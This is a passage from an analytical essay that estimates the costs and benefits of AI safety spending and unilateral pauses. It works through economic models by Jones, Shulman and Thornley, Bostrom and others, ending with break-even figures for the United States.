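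Jones puts cautious numbers into the rule. He sets the risk at 1 percent over two decades and η at 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk only to 0.9999 percent. He gets a v of about 180 by dividing $10 million by yearly consumption of $56,000. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

He concludes that it could be worth spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP. But 180 is a multiple of one year's consumption, so the result is best read as a single payment of about $1,000 a person, or 0.18 percent of consumption a year if spread over a decade.

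### The full model

Jones then specifies how spending affects the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove a share φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. To choose α, Jones asks what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety.

In his baseline, he assumes a 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years. He assumes that spending can remove up to half of this risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows the results when he changes one assumption at a time.

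| Assumption | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable part | 12.5 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9 |
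| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5 |

A higher risk or a higher value of life always justifies more spending, but greater effectiveness at reducing risk does not. Spending is a poor investment if it reduces risk only weakly, and if it is very effective, a smaller sum is enough.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he drew the assumptions at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and in 33.1 percent of the simulations it was zero. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent instead of 2 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share with no spending fell to 12.8 percent. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In his model this happens, for example, if the risk is only 0.1 percent or if spending can remove only a tenth of the risk.

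### A problem with units

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, but it would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

The cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model measures income in ten-year units but still values a life at 180 units, when the 180 refers to single years of income. Life therefore counts for ten times too much compared with spending.

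The error is easy to correct, because the formula for the best spending contains the risk and the value of life only as a product. Making the risk ten times larger has the same effect as making life ten times more valuable. So the best spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a 10 percent risk and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk. At Jones's 1 percent risk, the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best spending would be zero. The same error makes his simulation averages too high.

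As a result, the model no longer justifies very large spending against a risk of 1 percent. It still does if the risk is near 5 percent and arrives within about ten years. Five percent was the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but they were not estimating the risk over the next ten years.

The weakest input is still how well money reduces the risk. Nobody has measured this, so Jones lets the share of the risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate range from 0 to 99 percent. A government also cannot use the average over simulations to decide how much to spend, because the decision maker in each simulation chooses spending based on the true effectiveness, which a real government doesn't know.

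### One state and the whole risk

Jones models a decision maker with no rivals, whose spending lowers the risk from AI everywhere. The model therefore estimates what safety is worth to a society that controls all of the risk, while a state acting alone controls only part of it.

His own results show how much this matters. In the corrected baseline, spending can remove half of a 10 percent risk, and the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP. If displacement is 60 percent, the state's spending can remove only 20 percent of the risk, and the best amount falls to 5.9 percent of GDP. If half the danger also comes from foreign developers whom the state cannot affect, the removable share falls to 10 percent and the best amount is zero. People in that country would value safety just as highly, but their government's spending would reduce the risk too little to justify the expense.

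This problem may not apply to safety research if foreign developers adopt the results, so Jones's model fits spending on research better than it fits a halt to development. A country that halts development also loses the benefits of the AI it does not build, which are not a budget item.

### What humanity would pay

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, gives much larger figures because it measures something different. Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who acts for all of humankind in a world where AI makes the economy grow very fast, and they calculate what share of consumption people would give up, every year forever, to remove the risk of extinction completely. Unlike Jones, they do not ask how much safety a given sum can buy.

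People would give up at least about 70 percent of their yearly consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. They would give up 87.5 percent in the central case, where consumption grows by 30 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent.

This sounds impossible, but fast growth makes it easier to bear. People who kept one eighth of their consumption would be back at today's level in about seven years. Their published results fit a short formula for the share that people would keep:

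share kept = e^(−p(ln C₀ + g/ρ))

Here p is the risk, g is the growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. C₀ is today's consumption divided by the level at which life is no better than death. The results imply that C₀ is about 47,000, so someone who consumes $47,000 a year would find life worth living on slightly more than $1 a year. If C₀ were 50, people would give up 75 percent in the central case. In the case with 5 percent growth and a 5 percent discount rate, the figure would fall from 69 to 39 percent. These are still large sacrifices, but the "70 percent or more" figure depends on an assumption about extreme poverty that few people would accept.

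The calculation also assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption. Growiec and Prettner consider this conservative. If extra consumption mattered even less to rich people than this assumption implies, the planner would give up almost everything to avoid the risk, or would prefer not to build the AI at all.

None of these figures is the amount one government should spend. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that even if the United States stopped its own developers from racing, the effort would fail without cooperation from China and others.

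### The interests of people alive today

Shulman and Thornley come closer to a national calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They ask whether governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, often argue that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think this argument is unsuitable for a democracy because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject.

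In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they calculate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

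They then propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion. Americans already alive would receive about 80 percent of it, or $517 billion, so the benefit to them alone would exceed the package's cost.

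The arithmetic is cautious, but the 0.1-point reduction in risk is an assumption. Shulman and Thornley defend it by claiming that, across a large number of worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

Jones is far less optimistic about effectiveness. In his baseline, spending $400 billion would lower a 1 percent risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's lower figure is 20 times as large, and their preferred one is 100 times as large. Some of the gap is reasonable, because their package also covers nuclear war and pandemics, and the cheapest measures should come first. But there are no data to show which estimate is closer to the truth for AI.

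At most $10 billion of the package would go to AI, for research on safety and governance. At their cautious values, the benefit to the United States would cover that spending if the research lowered the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. This is a strong argument for funding research, but it does not show that slowing or stopping AI development would be worth the cost.

Shulman and Thornley also describe a measure that would be too expensive for the United States to take alone. It would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but the United States would gain only $646 billion. The measure would still be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

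### How large the loss could be

The table shows how far restraint costing $200 billion would have to lower the probability of each loss to repay its cost. For the global catastrophe, the cautious case uses $7 million a life and a 7 percent discount rate, and the other case uses $11.8 million and 3 percent. The figures for a million deaths and for the death of everyone use the health department's $14.1 million a life, without discounting.

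| Event | Loss to Americans ($ trillion) | Break-even risk reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One million American deaths | 14 | 1.4 |
| Another pandemic like Covid-19 | 16 | 1.25 |
| The earlier hypothetical example | 50 | 0.4 |
| Global catastrophe, cautious values | 646 | 0.03 |
| Global catastrophe, higher values | 1,610 | 0.012 |
| Death of all Americans | 4,650 | 0.004 |

The estimated loss varies more than 300-fold depending on the event assumed, but only by a factor of two or three depending on which official value of life is used. If a catastrophe could kill most Americans, the earlier example greatly understated the loss, and even a small reduction in the risk would justify the cost.

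### From small risks to everyone's death

The largest figures in the table come from multiplying a value per death, estimated from small risks, by a very large number of deaths. EPA says its rules typically change a person's yearly risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000. A 1 percent risk is ten times that upper limit, and extinction would mean certain death for everyone.

The multiplication fails for large enough risks, because hardly anyone could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Each further cut in risk is worth less to people who have already spent much of their income on safety. Jones's full model accounts for this and puts the best level of spending in his uncorrected baseline at 15.8 percent of GDP. A shortcut that ignores it would give about 40 percent.

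Cost-benefit analysts usually ask how much people would pay to avoid a risk. If they ask instead how much money people would accept to face it, the bias goes the other way, because many people would refuse any sum in exchange for certain death. A citizen whose government lets companies build dangerous AI might reasonably say that the second question is the right one, since she never agreed to the risk.

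A risk to everyone at once also differs from many separate risks. EPA lists features that affect how people see a risk, such as whether it is voluntary, controllable or catastrophic, and warns that applying a VSL from one kind of risk to another may introduce bias. Workers choose dangerous jobs and receive extra pay for them, which is not true of people exposed to AI. But researchers disagree about the size and even the direction of the correction, and EPA's science advisers supported adjustments only for the timing of a risk and for rising incomes.

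Multiplying the VSL by the population may understate the loss from extinction, partly because the VSL measures a death that other people survive. Someone who dies in an accident may leave children, friends and unfinished work that others can carry on. *The Economics of p(doom)* makes the related point that people may accept more risk to their own lives than humanity should accept to its existence, because having children is insurance against one's own death but not against everyone's.

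### Losses short of extinction

A VSL doesn't measure the loss in a future where people survive but lose control of their societies. The 2023 survey of AI researchers combined this outcome with extinction in one question, and Growiec and Prettner treat both as doom, but no wage study can show what people would pay to keep the power to govern themselves. An analyst could survey people instead, but few would have a settled view of what such a life would be like.

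Another approach is to assume that disempowerment would destroy some fraction of the value of people's remaining lives. If the fraction is one half, the loss is the same as if each life were worth $5 million instead of $10 million. In Jones's corrected model with a 10 percent risk, the best spending would then be 8.3 percent of GDP a year. This result depends heavily on the fraction, which is still a guess.

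Illness and hardship are easier to value. The health department uses quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as a fraction of a year in full health. It values a year in full health at $726,000 when it discounts at 3 percent. If a long failure of power grids reduced every American's quality of life by a tenth for one year, the loss would be about $24 trillion, more than the estimated $16 trillion cost of Covid-19 to the United States.

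A policy aimed at the worst case may also prevent smaller disasters, which an analysis that counts only extinction would miss. Shulman and Thornley argue that the measures they propose against pandemics would be worthwhile even if they only prevented pandemics like Covid-19. The evidence about such pandemics is also better, because they have happened about once a century. No similar record exists for AI, but a government might still find it easier to justify safety rules by citing the risk of attacks on hospitals or power grids than the risk of extinction.

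### People not yet born and people abroad

In the ozone case, most of the benefits went to people not yet born. A global catastrophe within ten years would mostly harm people alive now, so leaving out those born later reduces Shulman and Thornley's estimate by only about a fifth.

Extinction would also prevent people from being born, which raises the question of whether preventing a birth is a loss. This question hardly arose in EPA's ozone analysis, which projected a future American population and estimated how many people in it would get cancer. The VSL cannot be used to answer it, because someone who never exists cannot be willing to pay for anything.

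Jones tests a modest allowance for future generations. He adds a future population as large as the present one and values each future life at twice the remaining life of a typical living American. This triples the amount at stake and raises optimal spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

Growiec and Prettner include the whole future but give less weight to each later year, which keeps the total finite. With 30 percent growth, people would give up 81 percent of consumption to avoid a 10 percent risk of extinction at a discount rate of 5 percent, and 98 percent at a rate of 1 percent. At a rate of zero, a future without extinction would have infinite value, so no finite cost could outweigh even a small risk of losing it.

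Shulman and Thornley propose counting what living citizens would pay because they care about future people. If each American would contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on goods that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization. The calculation still counts only the interests of the country's own people, since their moral concerns are part of what they value. It also makes the value placed on the future depend on how persuasive its advocates are.

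The same method could include concern for foreigners, whom a unilateral calculation otherwise leaves out. Americans would be about 4 percent of a world population of 9 billion. If every life counted equally, a measure worth $646 billion to Americans would be worth about $17.6 trillion to the world. A policy can therefore fail a national test even when its benefits to the world far exceed its costs. The U.S. government has sometimes counted harm to foreigners, as the Biden administration did when it estimated the damage from carbon dioxide emissions.

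### The dispute over fat tails

So far the calculation has used one loss at a time. But AI could cause harms of many sizes, and the expected loss depends on how quickly their probability falls as they get larger. If losses ten times as large are a hundred times less likely, the largest disasters add little to the total. If they are only ten times less likely, each tenfold step adds as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit as larger losses are included. Statisticians call this a fat-tailed distribution.

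The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate change might have this structure. Scientists have little experience of extreme warming, so they cannot rule out disasters that would leave people with almost nothing. In many economic models, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. With a fat tail, the expected loss is then infinite, and society should be willing to pay almost anything to lower the risk. Weitzman called this result a dismal theorem.

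William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem depends on special assumptions and that people do not behave as if catastrophe were infinitely bad, since they accept tiny risks of death every day for small gains. Robert Pindyck argued that once welfare losses have a limit, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. Weitzman accepted that a limit removes the infinity but pointed out that the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the limit, and that nobody knows where it should be.

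Nordhaus and Pindyck have the stronger argument for a national calculation based on the VSL, because the loss cannot exceed the total value of all citizens' lives, about $4,650 trillion for the United States. Jones's model also avoids an infinite loss, because it treats death as the loss of a finite amount of future welfare. However, his welfare formula oddly implies that extreme poverty could be worse than death.

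Weitzman's warning still applies to analysts who consider only a typical disaster. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a loss above $1 trillion, and each tenfold larger loss is ten times less likely. The expected loss is about $490 billion if the analysis stops at $50 trillion, and about $940 billion if it continues to $4,650 trillion. Stopping at $50 trillion therefore leaves out nearly half of the expected loss, even though the chance of a loss above that amount is only 0.2 percent.

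## Step four: estimating what restraint costs

The EPA's $21 billion figure was the cost of making the same refrigerators, foam and electronics with fewer ozone-depleting chemicals. Frontier AI has no such substitute, so a country that stops developing it may have to go without any benefits the next models would have brought. The cost of restraint, C in the basic formula, can have four parts: compliance spending, lost economic growth, delayed medical advances, and loss of position to a rival.

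How many of these costs apply depends on the policy. Safety research costs little more than its budget. Binding standards impose compliance costs and perhaps some delay. A halt to frontier development has low compliance costs but incurs the other three costs in full.

### Compliance

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), which accompanied the proposed AI Act, estimated that compliance would cost a total of €100 million to €500 million by 2025. That was up to 4 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI, meaning systems that could seriously threaten people's safety or fundamental rights. Verifying compliance could cost another 2 to 5 percent.

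Other estimates from the time were higher. A study for the Commission put the cost at about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17 percent of the investment in it, according to the legal information service DataGuidance. The sharpest dispute was about quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to check its own work. The Brussels research institute CEPS (2021) estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to run. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, concluded from these numbers that a small business might pay up to €400,000 for a single high-risk product.

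The Commission had left this cost out. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought including it would be misleading because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures. CEPS points out that only a company with no such procedures would pay the full amount.

Even so, the Commission's total of €100 million to €500 million was probably too low. In November 2025 the Commission proposed simpler documentation for smaller companies and expected this to save at least €225 million a year, according to Eunews (2025). If the total were right, one change for only some of the companies would be unlikely to save that much.

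The Commission's summary of its assessment lists benefits of the Act such as less risk to safety and fundamental rights, legal certainty for developers and more public trust, but it puts no monetary value on them or on avoiding a catastrophe. The assessment also predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added before adopting the law in 2024. It therefore gives some idea of what AI rules cost but cannot show whether the benefits of rules for frontier developers would exceed their costs.

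For a leading AI state, compliance would be a minor cost even at the top of the Commission's range, 10 percent of investment. The share is probably much lower for frontier models, because most of the money goes to computing power, and a model that takes ten times as much computing to train does not need ten times as much documentation.

### Growth forgone

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk to business executives, Jones (2025) raised the possibility that AI is just the latest invention to keep that rate from falling. Most production needs many different tasks, and the ones AI cannot do may limit the gains from the rest. If so, the only economic cost of delaying AI would be the slowdown that AI would have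 prevented. Jones calls this view pessimistic and expects AI to change the world much more than the internet did, though perhaps over 30 years.

Michael Chui and colleagues at the consultancy McKinsey forecast in 2023 that AI and other automation would add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points to annual American growth until 2040. Other economists consider much faster growth possible. Jones has used 10 percent a year as an optimistic case. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses rates of up to 30 percent, on the reasoning that once machines can do all the work, the economy can grow as fast as people can add computers and robots. Computing power has historically grown by 20 to 30 percent a year.

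The next table shows what a one-year delay would cost under each forecast if AI raises growth for ten years and growth then returns to 2 percent. The delay lowers output in each of those ten years, and then the delayed economy catches up. American output starts at $28 trillion a year, and the discount rate is 3 percent.

| Growth with AI | Loss in the first year ($ trillion) | Present value of the ten-year loss ($ trillion) |
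|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (low end of the McKinsey range) | 0.17 | 1.6 |
| 3.8% (middle of the range) | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| 5.6% (high end of the range) | 1.0 | 11 |
| 10% (Jones's optimistic case) | 2.2 | 30 |
| 30% (full automation) | 7.8 | 269 |

The $200 billion cost in the earlier hypothetical example is close to the first-year loss in the top row but only an eighth of the ten-year loss. If the more optimistic forecasts are right, a halt would cost far more than $200 billion.

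A real one-year halt would probably cost less than the table suggests. Companies would keep using the models they already have, and most have hardly begun to reorganize around them. Jones notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy. If rival countries kept developing AI, companies might also buy models from them, which would reduce the loss of growth but make the country dependent on a rival.

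The largest numbers are also misleading because after ten years of 30 percent growth, people would be almost 14 times as rich as today, and an extra dollar would matter much less to them. Suppose a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich. Measured in dollars at today's incomes, the loss in the bottom row then shrinks from $269 trillion to about $21 trillion, and the loss in the row above it from $30 trillion to about $12 trillion. The faster AI makes the economy grow, the more the cost of delay depends on what extra money is worth to people who are already rich.

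### How much risk people would accept for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in an economics journal in 2024), Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. He asks how large that risk can be before people should refuse the technology.

In his simplest model, society chooses how many years to run the AI. Each year raises consumption by a rate g and carries a chance δ of extinction. Society should stop when

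v = g/δ

where v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so Jones sets v at 6. If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, people should run the AI until they are rich enough for v to reach 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. Consumption then has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years, and the risk of extinction over that time adds up to 33 percent. When γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich. Consumption then has to rise by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years, and the risk adds up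 to about 4 percent.

These results depend heavily on the assumed yearly risk. If it is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all, whatever the value of γ.

Jones's fuller model compares using AI, which carries a single risk of extinction at the start, with never using it. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. "Infinite wealth" is an extreme case in which AI removes every limit on consumption at once.

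| | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ close to 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In his 2025 talk, Jones summarized the first column as a 33 percent risk under logarithmic utility and "2% or less" with greater risk aversion. The "2% or less" matches the paper's result for a γ of 3, but the result for a γ of 2 is nearly 5 percent.

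When γ is above 1, satisfaction has an upper limit. With a γ of 2 and Jones's other numbers, a year of life is worth 6 units today and would be worth at most 7, even with infinite wealth. Money can therefore improve life by at most one sixth, which is little reason to risk everything. People who would get richer even without AI have even less to gain from it.

Longer lives do not run into this ceiling, because a person who lives twice as long can enjoy twice as many good years. Jones assumes that 1 percent of people die each year and discounts the future by another 1 percent a year, which makes a life worth about 50 discounted years. If AI halves the death rate, the total rises to about 67. People would be as well off with a 25 percent chance of losing those 67 years as with a certain 50, which is why the cutoffs in the last column are above 25 percent even for people who care little about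 extra income. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units" because, from one person's point of view, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are both death.

That equivalence is also a weakness. In the model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and that their view would justify lower cutoffs.

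### What a one-year delay costs in Jones's model

Jones's cutoffs apply to a choice between having AI and never having it. A pause only postpones the benefits, so the cutoffs are easy to misuse in a debate about restraint. His formulas can also be used to compare launching AI now with launching it a year later. With a γ of 2, 10 percent growth and halved death rates, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction from 5 percent to about 4.4 percent. If AI brings growth but no medical advances, a delay that lowers the risk from 2 percent to about 1.8 percent is enough. These are falls in total risk, so a state acting alone would have to achieve them after accounting for displacement.

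*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) adds a six-month pause for safety work to Jones's simpler model. It assumes that AI would bring 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and that the pause would cut this risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause's effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent. The pause raises that value only when extra wealth keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by a tenth. Discounting makes later benefits worth less, and in the other cases the loss from delaying faster growth exceeds the gain from lowering the risk.

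Houlden warns against taking the numbers literally. He also found that allowing for ordinary 2 percent growth without AI makes large risks less attractive. In the most affected case, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

### Medical advances delayed

A delay in medical progress can also be given a money value. If 1 percent of 330 million Americans die each year and AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay means 1.65 million more deaths, a cost of $16.5 trillion at $10 million a life. If AI would prevent only one in a hundred, the delay means 33,000 more deaths, a cost of $330 billion. Nobody knows where in this range the true figure lies, and Jones assumed a halved death rate to show how much medical progress matters.

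Most people who die in a given year are old, so valuing years of life instead of lives would give a lower total, unless the same advances also gave old people many more healthy years. New treatments also have to go through clinical trials and reach patients, so a year's delay in training a model would delay treatments by a full year only if research were the limiting step.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest claims about this cost. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die unless medicine changes. He considers only the interests of people who already exist.

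Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence works as intended, it keeps everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, instead of never, then raises average life expectancy as long as the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

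Like Jones's cutoffs, the 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also asks how long people should wait if safety work lowers the risk over time. With 40 years left on average, each person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying during a one-year wait. Under his assumptions, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction from 5 percent to below about 2.7 percent. This test is much harder to meet than the one from Jones's model, because Bostrom's basic model does not discount the future and assumes far longer lives.

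Bostrom usually favors launching advanced AI at once if the initial risk is low. Higher risks justify waiting, mostly for less than ten years. Waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. Discounting the future at 3 percent lengthens the delays because distant centuries of life then count for less.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. If developers can also test the system, they should launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. A state that followed this advice would restrain deployment more than development, and so would fall less far behind its rivals.

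In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic on LessWrong wrote that the paper's calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems and has "close to zero relevance for policy". The critic pointed out that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a count of life-years leaves this out.

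Bostrom replied that he considers this only one part of a more plausible moral view. When he posted the paper online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The objection about children is still serious for a national calculation, which is supposed to include whatever citizens care about. Counting life-years also makes an almost certain early death for everyone, with a small chance of living for many centuries, equal to 40 more years of ordinary life. Few people would agree to that exchange. Bostrom's versions with diminishing returns to longer life partly correct for this and result in longer recommended waits.

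He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less cooperative states or into secret military programs. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance in a dangerous leap when it ended. A temporary pause might become permanent, which would bring its cost much closer to the one in his go-or-never comparison.

### What waiting can teach

Delay may also let people learn whether the technology is dangerous before they depend on it, a benefit that growth forecasts leave out. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that this chance to learn can make slow adoption the best choice even for a decision maker who is indifferent to risk.

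In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster occurs if it is, and η is the chance that a sector cannot go back to the old technology. The lasting loss includes the damage and the output the sector could have produced with the old technology.

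In the numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is 50 percent. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so μ falls to about 13 percent after ten years and 8 percent after twenty, and more sectors can safely switch. The economy should take about 40 years to adopt AI fully if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

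In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Second, faster growth puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of it. If the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

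The example does not justify a short pause. After one year of waiting, the probability of disaster falls only from 20 to about 19.2 percent, so almost all the benefit comes from waiting for decades. The model also cannot assess the most optimistic forecasts, in which the economy grows by 10 or 30 percent a year, because it requires growth to stay below the discount rate, which is 4 percent in the example.

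Another limitation is that people in this model learn simply because time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers what happens if they can learn only by using it. Suppose using AI for one period brings a benefit worth 1 but may do damage worth 3. Without learning, it is worth using only if the probability of damage is below 33 percent. Now suppose that full use for one period would reveal whether the damage is real, and that people could then stop. Trying it becomes worthwhile at any probability below 50 percent, if both periods count equally. (Gans's January 2024 draft has a sign error in the general formula, so this figure comes directly from the payoffs in his model.)

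When people cannot stop using a technology, Gans finds that the answer depends on what they expected at the start. Optimists should slow down, because they might become stuck with something harmful. Pessimists who would otherwise have avoided the technology may have reason to try a little and see what happens.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which wide use can reveal while there is still time to respond. If a system might cause an irreversible catastrophe, developers need tests that expose the danger before release instead of relying on wide use to reveal it. Waiting has costs, and a pause brings the benefit of learning only if people run such tests and act on the results.

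Neither model includes a rival. If the harm stays within the country that uses the technology, as it would if AI tutors turned out to hold back schoolchildren, a careless rival makes waiting more attractive, because the cautious country can learn from what happens to the rival. If the harm crosses borders, a country that waits may learn that the danger is real only when a rival's system is already causing it. The argument for waiting is therefore weaker for worldwide catastrophes, which make up most of the estimated benefit of restraint, than for local harms.

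### Loss of position to a rival

Opponents of unilateral restraint rely on loss of position more than any other cost, but it has the least evidence behind it. Jones models a single decision maker with no rivals, as do Acemoglu and Lensman. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others but does not pursue the point. Race models include the winner's advantage, but researchers assume its size.

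The loss can be written as

cost of lost position = fall in the chance of leading × value of leading

The race-or-pause model in step one can be used to estimate the first term roughly. If one of two equally capable states pauses alone, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 percent, or by 32 percentage points. If a frontrunner with a 90 percent chance pauses alone, its chance falls to 67 percent, or by 23 points. If leading is worth $1 trillion to the equally matched state, pausing costs it about $320 billion. If leading is worth $60 trillion, because the loser would live under the winner's domination, pausing costs it about $19 trillion.

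No market price or past event shows which value is closer to the truth. Part of the value is commercial, and an analyst could estimate it from the profits that customers abroad would bring. The rest comes from military strength, influence over the rules other countries follow, and safety from coercion, which people prize highly but seldom trade for money. The value of these also depends on what the rival would do with a lead, and American and Chinese officials would presumably disagree sharply about that.

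The loss from restraint also depends on how long the restraint lasts. A country that is eight months ahead may lose little by pausing for six weeks, if it is still ahead when it resumes. The loss rises steeply near the point where the rival would overtake it, so an estimate for a long pause is a poor guide to the loss from a short one.

Analysts also have to avoid counting the same harm twice. If a rival takes the lead and its unsafe system causes a catastrophe, that loss belongs in displacement. Loss of position covers only cases where the rival's AI works as its builders intended. McGinnis warns about leaving military AI to less scrupulous states, and Amodei warns about authoritarian states building powerful AI first. Either outcome can involve both kinds of harm.

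Since nobody can measure the value of leading, it is most useful to ask how large it would have to be to change the decision. In the introduction's example, restraint lowers the risk of a $50 trillion catastrophe from 5 to 4 percent and leaves the state $300 billion better off. If the state and its rival are equally capable, that gain disappears once leading is worth about $940 billion. For the frontrunner with a 90 percent chance of winning, the threshold is about $1.3 trillion. Both amounts are less than 5 percent of one year's American output, so even a modest value for leading would reverse the result.

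## Step five: the calculation carried through for the United States, China and other states

The total for any state comes from one formula:

net benefit = L × r × (1 − d) − C

L is the state's loss if the catastrophe happens, r is the risk the state removes at home, d is displacement and C is the cost of restraint. The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured r or d for any country, and other reasonable inputs would give different totals. Unless stated otherwise, the catastrophe kills everyone in the country. A death avoided in ten years counts as much as one avoided today.

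### Break-even for the United States

About 340 million people live in the United States. At $10 million a life,

L = 340 million × $10 million = $3,400 trillion

so one percentage point of risk is worth $34 trillion. Gilson (2026) puts 1 percent of American GDP at slightly more than $310 billion. A measure that costs this much for one year breaks even if it lowers total risk by

$310 billion ÷ $34 trillion per point = 0.009 percentage points

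or about 1 in 11,000. At the health department's $14.1 million a life, 0.0065 points would be enough.

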